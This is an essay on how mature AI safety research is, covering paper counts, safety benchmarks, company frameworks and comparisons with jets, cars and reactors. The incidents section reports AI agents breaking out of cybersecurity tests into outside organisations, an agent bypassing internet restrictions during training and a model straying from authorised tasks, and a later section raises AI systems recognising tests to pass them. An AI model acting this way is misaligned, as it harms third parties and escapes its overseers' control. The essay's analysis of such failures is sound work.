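| Main contribution | Topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedies | Alignment training (457), safeguards (199), scalable oversight (164), control (9) | 829 | 36% |
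| Explanations | Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Tests | Red-teaming (286), evaluations of dangerous capabilities (55) | 341 | 15% |
| Tests and remedies | Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Monitoring | Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Mixed | Eight smaller topics | 150 | 6% |

Scalable oversight means helping people supervise systems whose work is too long or difficult for them to check on their own. Control means limiting what a system can do even if it works against its operators. The eight smaller topics include the safety of groups of interacting agents (45 papers), scheming and deception (34), and policy and governance (26).

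None of the 17 topics covers accident reports or failure statistics, and only one, policy and governance, is an obvious place for standards. This is partly because the papers appeared at machine-learning conferences, which reward new methods and are an unlikely place for inspection records. Even so, a reader of all 2,328 papers would learn a lot about proposed safeguards but little about how often they fail in ordinary use.

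The mix of research topics has changed quickly. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 through 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, scheming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Researchers may be responding sensibly to changes in the technology, since systems that act on their own bring hazards that image classifiers didn't. But companies may release a new generation of systems before researchers understand how the previous one fails.

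### Systems in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* measures how much research addresses what happens after AI systems are released. Strauss and colleagues searched papers from five large AI companies and six American universities for words related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They split credit for each paper among the institutions where its authors worked. By this count, 4% of corporate papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic papers (217 of 3,578) concerned these areas.

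These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, only a small minority of which concern safety, so they make safety researchers seem to neglect systems in use more than they do. The published tables also give the proportion of papers in each area that concern safety, so one can estimate that roughly one safety paper in six deals with one of these areas. This estimate uses rounded figures and ignores papers that belong to two areas. The keywords were also narrow. The medical ones, for instance, covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

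The research still has large gaps. Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers were about how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none studied addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use widely. Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and the models classified only 15–35% as dealing substantially with systems after release.

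Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Limited access to data is an equally good explanation. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong, but publishing those records could help people sue the companies. University researchers would like to study the records but mostly can't, which leaves the companies to compile most failure statistics.

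Tests before release can't replace such statistics. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

A system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. That would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what users do.

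In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli argues for searching for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. His team built an adversary, a program that looks for the inputs on which a model does worst. An adversary is good at finding rare failures, but it doesn't measure how often users will run into them. His team also tried to prove mathematically that a model could not break a stated rule. Such a proof covers every input within its scope, including untested ones, but it covers only the stated rule. Kohli acknowledges that people's descriptions of what they want from a machine are never complete.

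### Safety tests that measure something else

Some safety tests may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues took dozens of models and safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and compared the models' safety scores with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and report its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

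If the correlation between models' safety scores and their capability is r, then capability accounts for a proportion r² of the variation in safety scores. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 81%, so only 19% of the variation could reflect anything specific to safety. With a correlation of 0.5, 75% could. Ren and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on differential progress, meaning improvements that help safety more than they help a system's other qualities. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a badly designed test would have one too.

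Greater capability can make a model safer. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. Kohli would presumably welcome this, because he doesn't separate reliability from performance. But companies will pursue such improvements for commercial reasons anyway. If safety researchers spend their time on them, hazards that don't shrink as models improve will get less attention. Benchmarks on which more capable models score better look like tests of safety, so even a count of papers by kind of research can overstate how much anyone knows about controlling a hazard.

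### A field without a paradigm

Many people who work on AI safety think it is too early to compare their field with established engineering fields. They call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for an accepted example of good scientific work, including its theory, methods and instruments, that other researchers build on. Before a science has a paradigm, its researchers disagree about what the main problems are and what would count as solving them, and almost any line of research can seem as promising as any other.

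Research on alignment looked much like this in 2022. Some researchers worked on assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine is unsure what a person wants and has to learn it. Others worked on agent foundations, which tries to clarify what an agent is before anyone builds a powerful one. A third group tried to align systems built with existing machine-learning methods. Researchers disagreed about which approach was most likely to succeed, and prominent researchers admitted they were confused about basic concepts. Kuhn also associated a first paradigm with specialised journals, societies and a place in the curriculum, and AI safety still lacked most of these.

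Others in the field reject the label. They point out that many researchers choose a framework and then design a safety mechanism within it, and that complaints about a missing paradigm come largely from a few online forums. The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed give this view some support. Researchers who train agents under constraints share a mathematical definition of the problem, a set of simulated environments and an idea of what would count as an improvement, which is fairly close to what Kuhn called normal science.

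The two sides seem to have different parts of the literature in mind. There is a good deal of agreement about how to make a classifier tolerate noisy data, but very little about how to tell whether a system much more capable than its makers has the goals they intended. If the second problem matters most, agreement about the first isn't very reassuring.

The lack of a paradigm explains some weaknesses in AI safety practice much better than others. A committee writing a standard for aligned goals needs its members to agree on what those goals are, but developers can keep an agent off other people's computers without a theory of agency.

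### Frameworks, audits and safety cases

AI companies' own safety frameworks are the main documents of AI safety practice. They describe which dangerous abilities to test for and what protection a model needs if it has them. OpenAI's framework had a visible effect in September 2026, when the company announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities in this area, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

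These frameworks resemble standards, except that the company bound by one can rewrite it, as steamboat owners could not do with the 1852 law. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, introducing regular risk reports but withdrawing its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

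Outside checks may become more common. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and too recent to have produced results.

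A company would have to do more to produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones that critics can check. For example, a company testing agents that can hack computers might claim that the agents can't reach anyone else's machines, that staff would quickly notice if they did, and that somebody could stop them in time. If one claim proved false, readers would know which part of the argument to repair.

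### Incidents and pauses in 2026

All three of those claims would have been false of one OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

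On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the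 Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

These events are strong evidence against mature practice. Keeping a program under test away from other people's computers is one of the most basic safety precautions, and two leading companies failed at it in a year when two conferences alone accepted 999 safety papers. Only nine of the 2,328 papers in the conference count are about control, but that may not explain the failures, because isolating programs is an old problem in computer security with a large literature elsewhere. Filling the gap that Strauss and colleagues identified, in research on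 products in use, might not have prevented the failures either, because they happened during testing and training, before any release.

The aftermath may also be a sign of progress. OpenAI published a technical report within about six weeks of the attack, whereas the Babcock & Wilcox memo stalled inside the company for more than a year. Pausing training and shelving a model are expensive for companies in a race, so they are better evidence of real concern than a statement of principles. Companies that report their failures also look worse than those that don't, so a longer list of incidents may partly reflect more honesty.

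This second reading has limits. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive in this respect, though it came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and some of the breaches were months old. The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. Another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions less than a month after the largest training run resumed, so the summer's repairs were evidently incomplete.

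The companies' disclosures make it easier for outsiders to check what happened, and the pauses show that somebody was able and willing to stop the work. But mature practice would have kept the agents inside the test, and the failure rate is still hard to measure. Four breaches in 1,000 comparable tests would be a much worse record than four in a million. To let outsiders calculate that rate, the companies would have to publish how many such tests they ran, including those in which nothing went wrong.

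## How AI is compared with older technologies

Since nobody outside AI companies can yet calculate how often AI systems fail, people often judge AI by comparing it with an older technology whose record they know. The comparison is useful only if the two technologies share whatever made the older one safe or dangerous. Comparing AI with jet engines, aeroplanes, cars or reactors leads to a different conclusion in each case, and the histories of these technologies are detailed enough to check.

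### LeCun's turbojet

In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, told reporters in Paris that people were anxious about AI because they couldn't imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He said that nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930, just as nobody has invented human-level AI, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

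LeCun's choice of 1930 is awkward because Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet on 16 January that year. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses the hot gas both to drive the compressor and to push the aircraft forward. According to *The First Patent*, Whittle's drawing showed the whole layout, from the compressor through a ring of combustion chambers to the turbine.

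Some of the theory was older still. In 1926 A. A. Griffith, a government scientist, wrote a report on turbine design. According to Grace's Guide, he traced the poor performance of existing machines to blades that were stalled, like a wing at too steep an angle, and proposed a better shape. His engine would have turned a propeller, so it wasn't a turbojet. *Griffith's early ideas on turbomachinery aerodynamics* (Howell, 1976) lists the report as unpublished, and a reader's letter by Cowell, in *Hermione Giffard's thesis*, says that Griffith's papers stayed secret until 1976. A count of published papers on gas turbines in 1930 would therefore have missed this report, one of the most important on the subject.

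If an invention has to work, LeCun was right that the turbojet had not been invented by 1930, because Whittle had a design but no engine. His patent became public in April 1931, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, or in 1932, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002). His first engine ran in April 1937. A German jet flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941.

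Still, an engineer who wanted to study the hazards in 1930 would have known where to start. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle (1945) recalls that the main argument against gas turbines was that available materials couldn't withstand the temperatures needed to get enough useful work out of them. The Air Ministry rejected his proposal because it thought the practical difficulties were too great. The turbine turned out to be a weak point. In *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student*, Cohen and Knell (1996) report that a turbine failure ended tests of the second experimental engine, and that the third was wrecked in February 1941 when its turbine disc failed. A new nickel alloy eventually solved the problem of failing blades.

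Other hazards appeared only when Whittle's engine ran. In the first tests it repeatedly accelerated out of control to about half its designed full speed. Staff had often disconnected the fuel line, which could leave part of it empty. When that happened, the pump forced a valve fully open and fuel collected unseen in the combustion chamber. Nobody could have found this fault in 1930 because the fuel system had not been designed yet.

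So there was something definite to study in 1930, but LeCun's main claim still holds. Most of what made jets safe came from building and testing them. Some early work would also have gone out of date. Whittle's engine had a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outward, but by the early 1950s the axial type, which pushes air straight through, had replaced it in the more powerful engines. Research on how centrifugal compressors fail would have lost much of its value by then, though research on hot turbine blades would not have.

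Which date matches AI today depends on whether today's systems are early versions of human-level AI. LeCun told TIME's *Yann LeCun* that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines, and that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent one. If he is right, AI hasn't reached 1930, but if today's systems are early versions of human-level AI, it is well past 1937, because they already work and companies are selling them. LeCun also told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such machines safe, and proposed building in objectives that a system could not violate. So even he doesn't seem to think safety research has to wait until someone builds the machine.

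### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI will eventually deserve a good deal of safety work, but thinks most of it should come later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that by then people will know more about the problem and resources saved now will be worth more. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thought it would be absurd to found a field to study such things a thousand years early, because a field is useful only shortly before somebody needs it.

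The benefit of waiting to spend money on safety depends on how far away AI is. A million dollars set aside at 3% annual interest above inflation grows to about $19 million in a century but only $1.3 million in a decade.

Hanson makes an exception for sudden change. If one powerful system could appear without warning and quickly become impossible to influence, people would have to prepare beforehand, and not knowing the date, they would have to start now. He illustrates this with an average wait of two centuries. If the system is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance is half a percent a year. If the safety work takes 20 years and starts today, there is still a nearly 10% chance that the system arrives first. But if progress is so smooth that the wait varies by only 10% either way, the system arrives in 180 to 220 years, and the work can safely start 160 years from now.

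Robin Hanson thinks smooth progress is much more likely than a sudden breakthrough. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, and even the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly steadily. The most cited papers in any academic field also receive only a small fraction of its citations. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* replies that citations follow the same pattern in mathematics, yet Grigori Perelman suddenly announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 after a century of failed attempts. Powered flight also surprised most people when the Wrights achieved it.

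The same reply offers a better reason to start early that doesn't depend on sudden change. Today's research influences which kind of AI people eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to control. It is easier to persuade the world to abandon a dangerous design decades before it works than after somebody has put the code online. According to the reply, Hanson is right that there will be even more to do later, but researchers can already work on some questions, such as what exactly it would mean for a system to limit its effects on the world.

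Hanson restated his argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, June 2022), writing that knowing how a system does concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling it. He compared losing control of an AI to a coup by a company's managers, which owners already know how to guard against. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that experience with groups of people tells us little about controlling something much more intelligent than any of them.

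His premise that AI is far off looks weaker than it did in 2019, when he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and said that experienced researchers were pretty uniform in saying they were not close. Researchers no longer agree so widely on this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a chance of just under 30% that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about twice its author's previous estimate. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a similar shift among other experts, but also notes that AI still struggles to run a business and gives four reasons why human-level AI may still be a long way off. These forecasts could be wrong, and a 30% chance still means that full automation by the end of 2028 is less likely than not. Shorter forecasts also don't prove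 that change will be sudden, because fast, steady progress would shorten them too.

Hanson advised people to wait for concrete systems with concrete problems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were a concrete system with a serious problem, so his advice now supports a good deal of safety work, including research on how to contain such agents. He could still say that it is too early to study machines nobody knows how to build.

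### The Wright brothers as a model

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asks in The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* how to develop something that might cause a catastrophe. He points to the Wright brothers, for whom the catastrophe would have been dying in a crash. They practised cautiously with gliders and learned to control their machine before they added a motor. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power first, and his last machine fell into a river.

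Crawford doesn't claim that the pattern transfers directly to AI. He thinks experts in each field have to judge how careful to be. He also points out that the Wrights were lucky to face an obvious danger. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands, which many later had to have amputated. AI has hazards that are obvious and hazards that are slow to appear. Anyone can see that an agent shouldn't break into other people's computers, but the effects of long relationships with chatbots could take years to notice.

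As Crawford stresses, the Wrights worked by trial and error and had no adequate theory, but most of their errors did little damage because they made them with kites and a wind tunnel. AI developers who want to follow them need something similar, perhaps small models or simulated environments, where a failure is informative and hurts nobody.

The main objection to comparing AI with aircraft is that an aircraft can't recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass. An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might do so, and then ten thousand successful tests would show very little about how it would behave in use. People who work with bacteria or computer criminals are used to opponents that adapt, but aircraft engineers mostly aren't.

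Sceptics reply that AI has so far behaved like an ordinary technology, and that the power-seeking some researchers predicted hasn't appeared. The July break-in weakens this reply because OpenAI's agents worked against the limits of their test, but that alone doesn't show that they wanted power or were hiding anything. Crawford's lesson applies most safely to faults that appear whether or not a system can tell that someone is testing it.

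### Cars and reactors

Another comparison with cars is much less comforting than the Model T question. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Nader's criticism of carmakers to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a model performs.) They say carmakers treated each crash as an isolated case of human recklessness, and Nader replied that responsibility for safety was spread across society. They think AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat a good score as proof of safety.

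Kroll and colleagues rely on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organisations cause accidents together. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, a model used to choose patients for extra care estimated how ill they were from the past cost of their care. Because of inequality in American health care, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Kroll and colleagues also cite a related argument by the engineering scholar Roel Dobbe, that many AI safety methods confuse safety with better performance and pass responsibility to front-line developers or users.

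The history of cars supports only part of their case. Roads, drivers and laws all affected the death rate, but so did changes to single components, such as door latches and seat belts. Nader himself wanted manufacturers to change their cars. His example therefore supports the claim that manufacturers are responsible for safety more than the claim that technical fixes are overrated. The incidents of 2026 fit the system view better, since Anthropic's staff had set up the tests wrongly.

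Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about hypothetical future inventions, because such questions draw attention from systems in use. Nuclear history is evidence against this position, since the Reactor Safety Study produced useful findings about accidents that had never happened. It could do so because there were real reactors to analyse, which supports Hanson's argument.

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may mean either weapons or power stations. The comparison with weapons suggests state control and treaties between rivals, while the one with power stations suggests licences, inspectors and shared reports of mishaps. Neither fits very well, because bomb-makers need materials that are hard to obtain and a regulator can visit every reactor in a country, but anyone can copy an openly released model.

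The nuclear record is more useful for testing particular claims. LeCun says AI will run in a data centre "with an off switch", but a reactor has one too, and its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Hanson thinks liability insurance deals well enough with the danger that other people will lose control of their cars, planes or nuclear plants, but Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because insurance did not deal well enough with the danger from nuclear plants.

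Kroll and colleagues also describe how a comparison can cause accidents. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, Boeing didn't tell the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

### When one accident is too many

LeCun gave TIME a second version of his comparison, set in 1960. He said nobody would build the first transatlantic jet, fill it with a thousand people and send it across the ocean untested. Making airliners as safe as they are, he said, took decades of careful engineering. (Jets had carried passengers across the Atlantic since 1958, but his point doesn't depend on the date.) TIME's editors added that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

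Society accepted those deaths because each crash was limited and the survivors could learn from it. Critics object that learning from accidents fails if a single accident could be intolerable, and many people fear that AI could cause one. The usual reply is that smaller accidents will come first. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects annoying and grumpy machines long before truly dangerous ones. Schneier agrees that people will see new risks coming.

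How much warning to expect depends on how common small accidents are. Suppose that there are r small accidents for every catastrophe in the long run, that they arrive at random, and that the rates don't change. Then:

P(at least k small accidents before the first catastrophe) = (r / (r + 1))^k

In the first half of 1932, American airlines had about ten other accidents for each one that killed passengers. If a technology averages ten smaller accidents per catastrophe, the chance of at least ten warnings before the first catastrophe is only 39%. If it averages 100, the chance is 91%. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and this calculation overstates the value of the warnings, because a small accident may have a different cause from a large one.

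Warnings also have to lead to a remedy. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* describes a possible future in which AI accidents get worse each year, every proposed fix either fails or makes the systems less useful, and developers hope that the next, more capable version will solve the problem. Researchers may be able to study a misbehaving system and still not know how to repair it. Even a known remedy has to reach the operators, which it didn't at Three Mile Island.

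LeCun would reply that developers should test first, as Whittle's engineers did. Their engines broke on a test stand, and the chief engineer at the factory where they worked limited the engines to 12,000 revolutions per minute in the open building, so Whittle had to find another site for faster runs. Testing is a safe way to learn only if failures stay inside the test. Some of the most serious AI incidents in 2026 happened because failures spread beyond the test.

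### The choices behind a comparison

Everyone who compares AI with an older technology has to decide when each began, and that decision can determine the answer. The Model T went on sale in 1908, 22 years after Karl Benz patented his motor car. The table shows which year in AI's history would correspond to 1908 under different starting points.

| Starting point for cars | Starting point for AI | AI's equivalent of 1908 |
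|---|---|---|
| Benz's patent, 1886 | The workshop that gave AI its name, 1956 | 1978 |
| Benz's patent, 1886 | A neural network's win in a leading image-recognition contest, 2012 | 2034 |
| The Model T, 1908 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2022 |

Accelerationists who cite 30,000 papers are using the last row. The first row compares technologies at the same age and shows little difference, since hardly anyone had written about AI safety by 1978 either. The second row gives AI several more years to accumulate papers. LeCun, who is talking about human-level AI, would say that we can't start counting its age yet.

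It often makes more sense to compare technologies at the same level of use than at the same age, because a technology that few people use can do only limited harm, however old it is. By 1924 the United States had about one motor vehicle for every seven people. A large part of the public has now tried AI, so it resembles the car of 1924 more than the car of 1908. By 1924 people had already written a good deal about road safety.

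The definition of safety matters for jets, as it did for cars and the Wrights' gliders. When Whittle's team stopped the engine from racing out of control, they were both making it safer and making it work.

### Survivorship bias

The last choice is which older technologies to compare AI with. People who expect AI to turn out well often mention printing, trains and computers, all of which worried critics. Others object that this is *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some selection process. Technologies that proved too dangerous are no longer in everyday use, so they come to mind less readily.

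Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics warned about 100 technologies, and 60 proved safe and 40 unsafe. People still use all 60 safe ones but have given up 36 of the unsafe ones. Someone who takes examples only from technologies still in use will find that 60 out of 64, or 94%, were safe, although the true figure is 60%. Passenger airships, asbestos insulation and leaded petrol for cars are easy to leave out.

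A comment on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* defends the optimists by arguing that people may have predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies, and that nearly all the predictions were exaggerated or false. A complete list of these technologies would be good evidence, but whoever compiled it would have to choose the entries without knowing how each technology turned out. Some warnings also look exaggerated because people acted on them. A passenger on a western steamboat in 1860 might have dismissed the fears of 1838 without knowing that boilers now had to pass a pressure test every year. And no list can include a technology that killed everyone, so even a perfect record of survival is weak evidence about that danger.

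Pessimists choose their examples too. Kroll and colleagues draw on Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle, and say that people knew about the hazards before such disasters but did not act. Investigators search for missed warnings after a disaster but rarely after an uneventful year. To learn how well warnings predict disasters, they would have to search just as hard for ignored warnings about machines that never failed.

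Survivorship bias weakens an argument for AI's safety but gives no reason to think AI is dangerous. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing which technologies to compare, such as every new form of passenger transport since 1800, before looking at their records.

### Adjusting for the growth of science

Even with the right technology and the right year, 30,000 papers in 2022 are not equivalent to 30,000 in 1908, because researchers now publish far more about everything. A simple correction is to divide by the growth in scientific output:

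equivalent number in 1908 = number in 2022 / (1 + g)^114

Here g is the yearly growth rate and 114 is the number of years. If output grew at a plausible long-run rate of 4.1% a year, it rose about 98-fold, so 30,000 recent papers correspond to about 300 at the start of that period. Since ETO's papers come from six years, the fair comparison is with the six years up to 1908.

That is about 50 items a year worldwide, or one a week. Under a definition of safety as broad as ETO's, writers on motoring may well have produced that many, so the expected answer to the Model T question could be wrong.

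The correction is rough partly because small errors in the rate compound over 114 years. At 3% a year the equivalent is about 1,000 papers, and at 5% it is about 115. Science as a whole may also have grown at a different rate from engineering or computing. A measure of scientific output leaves out the magazines and official inquiries that covered motoring hazards in 1908. The correction also does not account for the size of the industry. AI in 2022 had far more researchers and money than motoring had in 1908, and a larger field should produce more safety papers even if its members are no more careful.

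Using safety's share of the literature avoids the problem of growth, but it requires a count of the whole literature. Nobody seems to have made one for early cars. For aeronautics, Brockett's bibliography lists 13,187 items up to July 1909. If 2.5% of them concerned safety, as ETO's totals imply for AI, there would be about 330, close to the 300 that the growth correction gives. The match is partly luck, because the bibliography covers all earlier years instead of six. The 2.5% figure is also low for aeronautics, since many authors in the field were studying how to keep flying machines from falling.
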